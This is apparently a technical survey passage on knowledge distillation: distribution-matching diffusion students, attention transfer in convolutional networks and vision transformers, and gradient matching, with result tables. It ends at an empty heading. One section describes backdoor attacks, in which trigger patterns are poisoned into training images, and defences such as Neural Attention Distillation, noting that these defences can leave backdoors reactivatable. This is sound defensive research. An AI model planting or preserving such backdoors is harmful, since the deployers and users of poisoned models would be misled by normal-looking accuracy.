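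For the earlier teacher that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, a student that always outputs 0.5 has an infinite divergence, because the teacher never produces that value. A student that outputs 0 and 1 equally often has a divergence of zero, while one that always outputs 0 has a divergence of only log 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss therefore penalises blur far more than missing variety. The group's earlier *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023) showed this problem in a toy example where the student found only the nearer of two clusters, so the researchers kept the regression loss alongside distribution matching.

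The 2024 method removed it. Yin and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares feature statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower:

| Training | FID |
| --- | --- |
| Distribution matching with regression | 2.62 |
| Without regression | 3.48 |
| Without regression, second diffusion model updated five times per student update | 2.61 |
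| The same, with an adversarial loss on real images | 1.51 |
| Adversarial loss alone | 2.56 |

Removing the regression loss made training unstable until the second diffusion model could track the student's changes. Image quality then returned to its earlier level with less computation. The improvement came from adding real images to training, which can correct the teacher's errors much as labels do in classification. After longer training, the one-step student reached 1.28, compared with 2.32 for the teacher's deterministic sampler and 1.36 for its best random sampler, both of which ran the network 511 times. However, the distilled students produced slightly less varied images than their teachers.

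Later work has kept this approach. *Data-free Multistep Diffusion Distillation* (2026) calls minimising the same divergence a common strategy, and *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) treats the regression loss as optional and leaves it out. A student trained this way no longer has to produce the same image as its teacher from the same noise.

In *Revisiting Diffusion Models*, Zheng and Yang (2025) dropped the distillation loss. They started the student from the teacher's weights, froze about 85% of them and trained the rest with an adversarial loss on real images. The one-step student reached an FID of 1.16 on the same ImageNet task. That score may overstate the quality of the images, because the discriminator used features from classification networks, and FID also relies on such a network. In Yin and colleagues' SDXL experiments, adversarial training alone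 gave a better FID than the full method (13.77 against 19.32), but the images followed the text prompts less closely and had worse detail.

Zheng and Yang argue that a one-step student and a many-step teacher reach different solutions, so copying individual images limits the student. They found that a one-step and a two-step generator were about equally close to the real images, but the FID between the two generators was 1.78. FID compares whole sets of images, so this does not measure how much the two differ on a given noise input. Stronger evidence is that freezing most of the weights worked well with the adversarial loss but badly with a loss that made the student imitate the teacher's outputs. This suggests that the inherited weights could already support one-step generation, while imitation required changing them.

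## Attention transfer in convolutional networks

Some segmentation and detection losses use the strength of the teacher's response to weight each position. In activation-based attention transfer, the student copies only that strength. Zagoruyko and Komodakis assume that the size of a unit's response indicates how important the unit is for a given image. They therefore reduce a layer's feature map to one number per position and train the student to reproduce the resulting pattern.

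They first looked at these maps in already trained networks. In a face-recognition network, the middle layers responded most around the eyes, nose and lips, and the last layers responded across the whole face. They also compared three ImageNet classifiers with accuracies of 62%, 73% and 77.3%, and found that stronger networks had peaks in places where weaker ones had none. This made it plausible that a weak network would improve by copying a strong one's map, but testing the idea required training a network to do so.

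### From channels to a map

Let $A_c(i)$ be the value of channel c at position i. Zagoruyko and Komodakis tried three kinds of mapping function:

$$F_{\text{sum}}(i) = \sum_c |A_c(i)|, \qquad F^p_{\text{sum}}(i) = \sum_c |A_c(i)|^p, \qquad F^p_{\max}(i) = \max_c |A_c(i)|^p$$

A higher power p puts more weight on the positions with the strongest responses. The maximum keeps only the strongest channel at each position, whereas the sums give more weight to positions where several channels respond.

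Take a grid of 2 × 2 positions, read row by row, and a teacher with two channels, (3, 0, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0). The functions give these maps:

| Function | Map |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of absolute values | (7, 0, 0, 1) |
| Sum of squares | (25, 0, 0, 1) |
| Sum of fourth powers | (337, 0, 0, 1) |
| Maximum absolute value | (4, 0, 0, 1) |

The choice of function made little difference in training. On CIFAR-10, one student had a test error of 8.77% without a teacher and between 7.93% and 8.09% with any of the four functions. The sum of squares gave the lowest error, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis used it afterwards.

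### The loss and where it applies

Before comparing two maps, the method flattens each into a vector Q and divides it by its length. With j running over the matched pairs of layers, the student minimises

$$L = H(y, q) + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left\lVert \frac{Q_S^j}{\lVert Q_S^j\rVert_2} - \frac{Q_T^j}{\lVert Q_T^j\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

where $H(y,q)$ is the usual label loss and β is the loss weight. The teacher's map (25, 0, 0, 1) becomes about (0.999, 0, 0, 0.040).

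A student with a single channel (1, 0, 0, 0.2) has the squared map (1, 0, 0, 0.04). The first and last positions are again in the ratio 25 to 1, so the normalised maps are identical and the attention term is zero. A student with the channel (2, 0, 0, 2) responds equally at both positions. Its normalised map is (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707), at a distance of

$$\sqrt{(0.999-0.707)^2 + (0.040-0.707)^2} \approx 0.73$$

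from the teacher's. The largest possible distance is √2 ≈ 1.41, for networks that respond at entirely different positions. Zagoruyko and Komodakis stress that training depends on the normalisation. Without it, the first student's map would be 24 units away from the teacher's, despite having exactly the right pattern.

They set β to 1,000 divided by the number of positions and by the batch size, which is about 0.12 for an 8 × 8 map and a batch of 128 images. Balachandran and Prashant, who followed the reference implementation, instead averaged the squared differences and kept β at 1,000.

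If teacher and student have the same depth, the loss can apply after every residual block. If the teacher is deeper, it applies at the end of each group, a run of blocks that share a grid size. If the grids differ, interpolation can resize one to match the other. The channel counts don't have to match, so the method needs no projector and adds no weights, which is one reason it remains in use. *DNAD* (2025), a method that searches for compact architectures, uses the sum of absolute values to compare layers with different numbers of channels. Attention transfer also adds very little computation to logit distillation, which already runs the teacher on every picture.

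### What the map leaves out

Write $a_i$ for the vector of all channel values at position i. The sum of squares is the squared length of this vector. If R is any rotation or reflection of the channels, then

$$\lVert R\,a_i\rVert^2 = a_i^\top R^\top R\, a_i = \lVert a_i\rVert^2$$

so the map stays the same. It would stay the same even if every position had its own rotation. The other functions lack this exact property. They don't change if two channels swap places, but the sum of absolute values is 7 for the vector (3, 4) and 5 for its rotation (5, 0).

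At the first position of the grid, the teacher's vector is (3, 4). Suppose the first channel detects wheels and the second detects fur. A student with (5, 0) there has detected only wheels, and one with (0, 5) only fur, yet both match the teacher's map. The student therefore learns where the teacher responds but not what it computes there. The normalisation also removes the overall size of the response.

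The gradient shows the same limit. With $m_i = \lVert a_i\rVert^2$ for the student's map value, the attention loss changes the student's vector at position i along

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = 2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\;a_i$$

which is parallel to the vector the student already has. The loss can only ask for a stronger or weaker response at that position. Full-feature matching without a projector has the gradient $2(a_i - t_i)$, where $t_i$ is the teacher's vector, and so pulls the student towards the teacher's particular mixture of channels. Filters are shared between positions, so attention transfer does change the student's features indirectly, but it never favours the teacher's features over others of the same strength.

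Attention transfer may help because it avoids several of the difficulties of matching full features. The student can learn features that suit its own classifier. Even a narrow student has enough capacity to match the attention map, because the target is one number per position. The map can still make learning easier, since knowing which part of a picture matters narrows down what could explain the label.

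The map discards the direction of the vector. If the teacher's vector on the object is (1, 0) for every car and (0, 1) for every cat, the maps for the two classes are alike wherever the objects have the same outline. The student then has to learn the difference from the labels. The problem of scale also remains, because large channels dominate the map whether or not they are useful.

Huang and Wang (2017), in *Like What You Like*, show how to keep more. They treat each channel's pattern of responses as a sample from a distribution and train the student to match the teacher's distribution. The simplest version compares only the average pattern, which is attention transfer with the sum of absolute values, apart from the normalisation. A richer version compares the inner products of all pairs of positions:

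$$g_{ij} = a_i^\top a_j$$

The diagonal entries $g_{ii}$ are the sum-of-squares map. The other entries measure whether two positions contain similar features. In the grid, the teacher has (3, 4) at the first position and (1, 0) at the last, with an inner product of 3. A student with (5, 0) and (0, 1) has the same attention map, but its inner product is 0, so the richer loss penalises the difference. Applying the same rotation at every position still leaves the loss unchanged. The pairwise segmentation loss described earlier is nearly the complement of attention transfer, because it scales every position's vector to length one, which keeps the similarities and removes the map.

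### Results on CIFAR-10

Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared their method with full-feature matching and logit distillation on four pairs. Two numbers describe each WRN, its depth and its width, so WRN-40-2 has 40 layers and is twice as wide as WRN-40-1. NIN, or Network-in-Network, is an older convolutional design. The table gives the test error in per cent, as the median of five runs:

| Teacher → student | Labels only | Full features | Attention maps | Logits | Attention and logits | Teacher |
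| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIN-wide → NIN-thin | 9.38 | 9.05 | 8.93 | 8.55 | 8.33 | 7.28 |
| WRN-16-2 → WRN-16-1 | 8.77 | 8.51 | 7.93 | 7.41 | 7.51 | 6.31 |
| WRN-40-1 → WRN-16-1 | 8.77 | 8.62 | 8.25 | 8.39 | 8.01 | 6.58 |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | 6.31 | 6.24 | 5.85 | 6.08 | 5.71 | 5.23 |

Attention maps beat full features in all four teacher–student pairs. On average, attention maps improved accuracy over training on labels alone by 0.57 percentage points and full features by 0.20, or 57 and 20 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. The full-feature students were given a reasonable setup, with normalised features and a loss weight that decayed during training, because both improved their results, and a 1 × 1 convolution where the shapes differed. They were not trained with the two-stage FitNets procedure.

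Full-feature matching gained only 0.15 and 0.07 points in the last two pairs, where teacher and student have the same width, less than it gained in the two pairs with a narrower student. Equal widths did not make it effective in the CIFAR-100 benchmark either.

Logit distillation beat attention transfer in two of the four teacher-student pairs. Attention transfer won in the other two, where the teacher had 40 layers and the student 16, which suggests that it works better than logit distillation when the networks differ in depth. Combining the two methods gave the lowest error in three pairs, so each apparently adds something the other lacks.

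Matching the attention map of a single group works almost as well as matching all three. With the WRN-16-2 teacher, the student's error was 8.11%, 7.96% or 7.97% when only the first, second or third group's map was matched, compared with 7.93% for all three. These experiments have no control for the maps themselves, such as a student trained on maps from an independent teacher.

### ImageNet and fine-tuning

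On ImageNet, attention transfer from a ResNet-34 lowered a ResNet-18's error from 30.4% to 29.3%. The teacher's error was 26.1%, so the student closed about a quarter of the gap. Zagoruyko and Komodakis matched only the last two groups and did not tune the settings for ImageNet. With the settings they had used on CIFAR, logit distillation slowed the student's learning, and they could not get a benefit from it.

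That failure probably came from the settings. In *Residual Knowledge Distillation* (2020), all three signals raised the student's accuracy by about one point for the same pair, from 69.57% without a teacher to 70.76% with logit distillation, 70.73% with attention maps and 70.66% with full features.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis also fine-tuned the two networks, which had already learned ImageNet, on two collections with about 5,000 training pictures each. One contains 200 species of bird (CUB) and the other contains indoor scenes. The fine-tuned ResNet-34 then taught the ResNet-18. The errors were as follows:

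| Training | Birds | Indoor scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| Logit distillation | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Attention transfer | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| Teacher | 26.5% | 26.0% |

The text of the paper contradicts this table. It describes the two methods as equally good on scenes and attention transfer as much better on birds, and suggests that intermediate attention matters more for telling similar classes apart. In the table, the methods tie on birds and attention transfer leads on scenes. If the table is right, attention transfer has no advantage on birds for the paper to explain.

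An experiment in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) fits the table better. It trained a small VGG network from scratch on the indoor scenes, with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 as the teacher. Adding attention maps to output matching raised accuracy from 65.22% to 67.24% with all the pictures, but lowered accuracy from 17.08% to 16.53% with only five pictures per class. Attention maps can therefore improve on output matching alone for scenes, but the experiment didn't include birds.

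### Later comparisons

Other groups have since tested the 2016 ranking on more pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows come from Huang and Wang, the next four from *It's All in the Head* (2022), and the last from *Residual Knowledge Distillation*.

| Dataset, teacher → student | Labels only | Full features | Attention maps | Logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-1001 → Inception | 94.20 | 95.25 | 95.36 | 95.53 |
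| CIFAR-100, ResNet-1001 → Inception | 74.37 | 76.52 | 75.69 | 77.82 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 → ResNet-20 | 69.06 | 68.99 | 70.22 | 70.67 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 → ResNet-32 | 71.14 | 71.06 | 72.31 | 73.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 → ResNet-20 | 69.06 | 69.21 | 70.55 | 70.66 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32x4 → ResNet-8x4 | 72.50 | 73.50 | 73.44 | 73.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 68.06 | 71.66 | 70.74 | 72.39 |

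Attention transfer outperformed training on labels alone in all seven rows. It beat full-feature transfer in four, so its advantage over full features is less general than the 2016 table suggests. It beat logits in only one row, by 0.11 points. Every teacher here is deeper than its student, so the 2016 hint that attention transfer is the better choice for a shallower student has not held up.

The Inception student reached 76.54% on CIFAR-100 with Huang and Wang's richer loss, which uses the inner products between positions. That is 0.85 points higher than with attention maps and level with the result for full features. The similarities between positions evidently contained useful information that the attention map had discarded.

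### Agreement with the teacher

Zagoruyko and Komodakis did not measure fidelity. They show a few test pictures of indoor scenes on which the student's attention map looks more like the teacher's after transfer, but similar maps do not imply similar predictions. Similar maps do not guarantee higher accuracy either, since Balachandran and Prashant later brought a student's map far closer to the teacher's without improving the student's accuracy.

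Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, measured the agreement that was missing. A ResNet-34 that had trained on all of ImageNet taught a ResNet-18 that had either the full training set or only part of it. Each cell gives the student's accuracy, then its agreement with the teacher, both in per cent:

| Training pictures per class | Labels only | Attention maps | Logits |
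| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 23.3 / 24.8 | 38.3 / 41.1 | 49.8 / 55.5 |
| 200 | 47.0 / 50.2 | 54.7 / 59.0 | 63.1 / 71.9 |
| All | 69.8 / 76.8 | 69.7 / 74.9 | 71.8 / 81.2 |

With the full training set, the attention student was as accurate as the label-only student but agreed with the teacher less often. The lower agreement may be specific to this setting, because attention transfer raised both accuracy and agreement by 0.3 points with B-cos networks, which are designed to make predictions easier to explain. Neither result suggests that copying the attention maps makes the student's predictions noticeably more like the teacher's when data are plentiful.

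With 50 images per class, attention transfer helped a great deal, though less than logit distillation. The teacher was trained on far more images than the student, so the student could learn much more from it. The student's agreement with the teacher rose by 16.3 points and its accuracy by 15.0, so most of the added agreement could come simply from the student being right more often.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose that the student copy a different map, produced by GradCAM, a method for explaining predictions. GradCAM weights each channel by its effect on the score of the predicted class, then adds the channels up. Two channels that respond equally strongly can contribute very differently, so the map depends on what the network has detected as well as where. Adding this map to logit distillation raised agreement from 55.5% to 61.7% with 50 pictures per class, but only from 81.2% to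 81.6% with the full training set.

### Matching input gradients

The 2016 paper also defines attention in a way that doesn't involve channels at all. If a small change to a pixel would change the loss a lot, the prediction depends heavily on that pixel. The gradient-based method computes this sensitivity for both networks and penalises the difference:

$$J_S = \frac{\partial L_S}{\partial x}, \quad J_T = \frac{\partial L_T}{\partial x}, \qquad L = L_S + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert J_S - J_T\rVert_2$$

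where x is the picture and $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the label losses of student and teacher. Both gradients have the size of the picture, whatever the architecture. Training is slower because the program first computes $J_S$ by an ordinary backward pass and then needs a second one to find how $J_S$ changes with the student's weights.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis tested the method in single runs on CIFAR-10 with a thin NIN without batch normalisation:

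| Training | Uses a teacher | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | no | 13.5% |
| Penalty on the size of the student's gradient | no | 12.5% |
| Gradient-based attention transfer | yes | 12.1% |
| Logit distillation | yes | 12.1% |
| Penalty for gradients that differ when the picture is mirrored | no | 11.8% |
| Activation-based attention transfer | yes | 11.2% |

Two of these methods have no teacher, which makes them useful controls. The penalty on gradient size gained 1.0 points, compared with 1.4 for gradient transfer, and the mirror penalty gained more than either. The activation-based method had the best result, but it used a different teacher, trained with batch normalisation.

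There is a reason why gradient transfer should resemble the simple penalty. By the chain rule, with $z_k$ for the logits,

$$J = \sum_k (q_k - y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

When the teacher is confident and correct about a training image, every $q_k - y_k$ is close to zero, and so is the teacher's gradient. Matching that gradient then amounts to making the student's gradient small.

Srinivas and Fleuret avoid this by matching the gradients of the networks' outputs instead of their losses. They also explain what such matching does. Suppose student and teacher have the same output at a training point, but the teacher's output rises with a slope of 2 and the student's is flat. If we shift the input by 0.1 in either direction, the outputs differ by 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04, which is 0.1² × 2². In general, for small random noise ξ with standard deviation σ,

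$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(T(x+\xi)-S(x+\xi))^2\big] \approx (T(x)-S(x))^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla T(x)-\nabla S(x)\rVert^2$$

where T and S are the two outputs. Matching gradients is therefore equivalent to distillation on slightly noisy copies of the training pictures. It addresses the problem that a student can match its teacher at the training points and differ between them, though only very close to those points.

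The benefit of gradient matching depended on the amount of data. With five CIFAR-100 pictures per class, adding it to labels and output matching raised a four-layer student's accuracy from 26.97% to 33.39%. With 100 pictures per class, accuracy rose from 50.92% to 52.43%, but with all 500 it fell from 56.65% to 54.57%. In deep networks, training could hardly reduce the gradient loss. When Srinivas and Fleuret matched the gradients of attention maps, the loss fell by 26% at the shallowest layer they tried and by only 1% at the deepest.

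### Removing backdoors

Attention maps are also used in security. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training pictures so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. The network behaves normally on ordinary pictures, so its test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses attention transfer to remove the backdoor with a small set of clean pictures.

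Attention transfer can also be used to weaken a backdoor in a compromised network. A copy of the network is first fine-tuned on 5% of the clean training data, which weakens the backdoor, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original compromised network is the student. It trains for a few passes on the same clean images with the label loss and the sum-of-squares attention loss at three depths. The two networks are the same size, so the purpose is not compression.

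Averaged over six attacks on a small WRN, the share of triggered pictures that the network labelled as the attacker intended fell from 99.04% to 7.22%. Fine-tuning alone left it at 37.36%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 83.50% to 80.83%, about the same drop as with fine-tuning. The teacher's maps seem to matter, because when the student was an already fine-tuned network, a teacher with the backdoor intact reduced the attack's success only slightly, while a fine-tuned teacher reduced it drastically.

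For one attack, the researchers also tried matching the raw feature maps. The trigger then still worked 98.44% of the time, compared with 3.81% for attention maps, the largest difference between the two signals in any of these experiments. The researchers point out that clean pictures hardly activate the channels that respond to the trigger, so matching channel by channel barely changes those channels. They argue that matching a summed map also trains these channels, even when they are inactive. The gradient derived above contradicts this for the sum of squares, because it is proportional to the channel's own value and so is zero when the channel is inactive.

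Raw matching also did much worse than fine-tuning alone, after which the same attack succeeded 17.18% of the time. This may be because the teacher began as a copy of the student. Their features on clean pictures are still similar, so matching every channel may keep the student close to its starting point, with the backdoor in place.

The loss weight must be chosen carefully. Li and colleagues used a different weight for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do directly. They suggest raising the weight until accuracy on clean pictures falls too far. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) reports that, against one attack on ImageNet, a weight of 5,000 kept accuracy at 79.98% but left the attack's success rate at 88.34%, while a weight of 10,000 lowered the success rate to 2.99% but also reduced accuracy to 53.75%. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers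 for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports fewer successful attacks and better accuracy when the student also matches the relations between different attention maps.

Neural Attention Distillation has become a standard baseline. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes it among 32 defences and describes the field as an arms race in which new methods are soon evaded. Neural Attention Distillation has had mixed results against newer attacks. It sharply reduced the backdoor in *BackWeak* (2025), with some loss of accuracy, but had little effect on the one in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), where the researchers adapted the defence to the image encoder of a vision-language model.

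A low attack success rate may not mean that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) finds that defences based on fine-tuning often leave the learned backdoor features in the network, where an attacker can reactivate them. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports the same problem for Neural Attention Distillation. The original trigger mostly stopped working, but other triggers still activated the backdoor in most cases.

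## Attention transfer in vision transformers

A transformer uses its self-attention maps to compute its output, so a researcher can give a student the teacher's maps, let it learn everything else from scratch, and see how much of the teacher's advantage the student gains. This experiment is not possible with activation attention maps, because a convolutional network does not use them in its computation.

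The experiment is clean because tokens exchange information only through these maps, as one formula shows. Let X hold the tokens of one picture, one per row. Leaving out the scaling factor again, a single attention head computes

$$Y = A\,X W_V, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\big(XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top\big)$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the learned weights that produce the queries, keys and values. The map A multiplies from the left, so it mixes rows, and no other part of the layer does. If A were the identity matrix in every layer, each token would pass through the whole network without receiving anything from the others.

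Suppose the class token puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three patches that show a wheel, a window and the sky. If a student has this row of the attention map and its values for the patches are 4, 2 and 10, it computes 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 10 = 3. The sky patch doesn't affect the result, whatever its value. The map doesn't determine what the 4 and the 2 represent, so the student has to learn that from the labels.

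Two obstacles to full-feature matching disappear here. A map has one row and one column per token, so its size does not depend on the number of channels, and a narrow student needs no projector. The coordinates of the features don't matter either. If a rotation R turns every token of the teacher, and the query and key weights turn with it, then

$$(XR)(R^\top W_Q)\,\big((XR)(R^\top W_K)\big)^\top = XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top$$

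and the map stays the same.

However, the maps are not completely separate from the features, because the teacher computes its maps from its features. The maps therefore contain information about the picture, such as which patches belong to the same object. They are also large. A ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, produces about 15 million attention weights for one picture, roughly a hundred times as many numbers as are in the picture.

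### Copying and distilling the maps

Li and colleagues, the group that worked on self-attention rather than the one that removed backdoors, transferred the maps in two ways. In attention copy, the frozen teacher processes every picture alongside the student, and each head of the student uses the teacher's map in place of its own:

$$Y_s = A_t\,X_s W_V^{s}$$

The student starts from random weights and trains on the labels. It learns no queries or keys, because the teacher supplies the attention maps. This isolates the maps' contribution well, but the teacher has to run whenever the student does, so the method is an experiment rather than a practical tool.

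In attention distillation, the student computes its own maps, and an extra term in the loss pulls them towards the teacher's:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \sum_{l,h} H\big(A_t^{l,h},\, A_s^{l,h}\big)$$

The sum runs over the chosen layers l and their heads h, H is the cross-entropy between corresponding rows of the two maps, and λ is the loss weight. If a row of the teacher's map is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a student that spreads its attention evenly has a loss of 1.10 on that row, and a student that matches the row exactly has a loss of 0.80, the lowest possible. The gradient with respect to the student's scores before the softmax is $A_s - A_t$. For the evenly spread student it is about (−0.37, 0.13, 0.23), so training raises the first score and lowers the other two. The student can still depart from the teacher's map where the label loss has a stronger gradient. After training, the student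 runs without the teacher.

### Matching the accuracy of fine-tuning

The teacher in the main experiment was a masked autoencoder, a ViT-L that had learned to reconstruct ImageNet pictures with missing patches and had never used a label. The usual way to turn such a network into a classifier is fine-tuning, which starts from all the pre-trained weights and continues training on the labels. Li and colleagues compared this with transferring only the maps to a new ViT-L:

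| Training on ImageNet labels | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| Attention copy | 85.1% |
| Attention copy, maps from the fine-tuned network | 85.6% |
| Attention distillation | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 85.7% |

Copying the attention maps recovered 2.1 of the 2.7 points that separate fine-tuning from training from scratch, and distilling them recovered all 2.7. Li and colleagues think distillation did better because the student could adapt maps that the teacher had learned for reconstruction. The result for the fine-tuned network's maps supports this, since those maps had already been adapted to classification.

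Two controls show that an arbitrary fixed pattern of attention does not help. With maps from an untrained network, the student reached 72.7% accuracy when the maps were copied and 76.3% when they were distilled, both far below training from scratch. In the second control, the student received the pre-trained teacher's maps averaged over many pictures, so it used the same maps for every input. It reached 79.7%, also below training from scratch, so the useful information lies in how the maps vary from picture to picture.

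Full-feature matching with the same teacher reached 81.3%, 4.4 points below attention distillation. It is unclear whether this beat training from scratch, for which the paper reports 83.0% in its main results but 79.7% in this comparison. The teacher's features suited reconstruction, and fine-tuning changes them considerably in the second half of the network, so a student that matches them learns to reproduce features that a good classifier would not keep.

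The results from other teachers were more modest, and attention copy from two of them did worse than training from scratch. This contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that attention copy achieves most of the benefit of every pre-training method they tried. Copying from MoCo-v3, which learns by comparing altered versions of pictures, gave 82.5%, half a point below training from scratch. Copying from a masked autoencoder of the smaller ViT-B size gave 82.0%, against 82.5% from scratch. Distillation did better than training from scratch in both cases, at 83.3% and 83.4%. The best student overall copied its maps from FLIP, a network trained on two billion captioned pictures, and reached 86.6%, compared with 87.4% for fine-tuning FLIP itself.

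### Equal accuracy with different features

The student might have reached 85.7% by relearning the features that fine-tuning produces. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways, both using the fine-tuned network as the reference because the pre-trained teacher has no class outputs and its features change during fine-tuning.

The first test was centred kernel alignment. The numerator of the formula given earlier can be rewritten as

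$$\lVert S^\top T\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{m,n} (SS^\top)_{mn}\,(TT^\top)_{mn}$$

where $(SS^\top)_{mn}$ is the similarity between pictures m and n in the student, and $(TT^\top)_{mn}$ is the similarity between the same pictures in the reference network. CKA is thus the cosine between two tables of similarities. Take four pictures, a red car, a blue car, a red cat and a blue cat. A network with one feature that separates cars from cats gives (1, 1, −1, −1), and one that separates red from blue gives (1, −1, 1, −1). Their CKA is 0. A network that gives (−3, −3, 3, 3) has a CKA of 1 with the first, because it groups the pictures in the same way.

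By this measure, the attention-transfer students were about as dissimilar to the fine-tuned network as a ViT-L trained from scratch. The measure can detect shared features, since the pre-trained and fine-tuned networks scored as very similar in their early layers, as expected. However, it can miss features that carry the same information but differ by a non-linear transformation.

The second test therefore compared predictions by averaging the class probabilities of the fine-tuned network, $p$, and the distilled student, $q$, to form an ensemble that predicts with $(p+q)/2$. Averaging would gain nothing if the two networks made identical predictions. The ensemble reached 86.3%, 0.6 points better than either network alone.

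The ensemble's gain of 0.6 points shows only that the two networks disagree on at least 0.6% of the pictures. When both rank the same class first, their average does too, so the ensemble can change the fine-tuned network's answer only where they disagree. Top-1 agreement, compared with a control such as two networks fine-tuned separately, would have shown how different the student is. The CKA result is stronger evidence that the student learned its own features.

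### New kinds of picture

Two networks with the same accuracy but different features may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers on four collections that share ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs gathered the same way as the originals. They also trained on three editions of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with many rare species, still with a teacher pre-trained on ImageNet.

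| Test | From scratch | Attention copy | Attention distillation | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 83.0% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 32.0% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 51.9% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0% | 43.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 75.9% |
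| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 79.9% |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% |

The distilled student matched the fine-tuned network's accuracy on ImageNet but generalised less well, scoring lower on all four shifted test sets. The gap on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, was only half a point and could be due to chance, but the other three gaps were between 2.2 and 2.8 points.

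The missing features are the likely cause, because the copied student had the teacher's exact maps in every layer and was also less accurate than the fine-tuned network on all four collections. The copied student did slightly better than the distilled student on renditions and sketches, although it was less accurate on ImageNet, so the students' ranking on ordinary photographs did not carry over to those two collections either.

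Distillation preserved much of the benefit of pre-training. On ImageNet-A, it recovered 91% of the gap between training from scratch and fine-tuning, and on renditions and sketches it recovered about two thirds.

The gaps on iNaturalist are wider, between 3.8 and 6.6 points for distillation. The loss weight may explain part of this, because the researchers used the best weight only for their main result, but the lower default reduced ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that attention maps learned on one dataset suit another less well. Their experiments with other pre-training data are consistent with this. When the masked autoencoder was pre-trained on COCO, fine-tuning it for ImageNet gave 85.2% accuracy, only half a point less than with ImageNet pre-training, while copying its attention maps gave 83.1%, two points less.

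### Teachers whose maps do harm

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiment with 20 pre-trained teachers from 11 families. Each teacher passed its attention to a standard vision transformer of the same size. Seven families improved the student's performance: DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE (masked autoencoders), iBOT, SigLIP 2 and SAM. The other four reduced it: CLIP, BEiT v2, DINOv2 and DINOv2 with extra tokens called registers. The worst teacher, a base-sized DINOv2 with registers, left its student 5.1 points below one trained without a teacher.

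These are the changes in ImageNet accuracy for the small teachers, in percentage points. The student without a teacher reached 63.1%, and the standard deviation over three runs was below 0.2 in every case.

| Teacher | Copy | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT | +12.2 | +12.4 |
| iBOT | +11.9 | +12.1 |
| DINO | +11.1 | +12.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| DINOv2 with registers | −2.9 | −0.9 |
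| DINOv2 | −3.2 | −1.5 |

The students trained for only 20 passes through the data, and their accuracy was still far below the roughly 80% that a fully trained transformer of this size reaches. The large gains therefore partly reflect how much faster a student learns with good maps. For example, distilling MoCo-v3's maps gained 7.5 points here, but only 0.3 points for Li and colleagues, who trained a larger student for 200 passes.

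A slow start could also explain the harm, so Qin and colleagues extended distillation to 100 passes for DeiT, DINO and the two DINOv2 teachers. DeiT and DINO still helped, while both DINOv2 teachers still hurt, and the students showed the same split on all four shifted versions of ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, for example, DINO's student was 6.0 points better than the one without a teacher, and DINOv2's was 2.5 points worse. Qin and colleagues did not run this longer test on the other harmful families, CLIP and BEiT v2.

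Qin and colleagues' attention copy also seems to differ from the earlier method. They define it as giving the student the teacher's attention weights, such as $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and keeping them frozen. This does not reproduce the teacher's attention maps, because the student applies the weights to its own tokens. Elsewhere, however, they treat the student's maps as identical to the teacher's, which would be true only if the maps themselves had been copied. The distillation results don't have this ambiguity, and they match the copying results on which teachers help the student and which harm it.

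### Locating and repairing the fault

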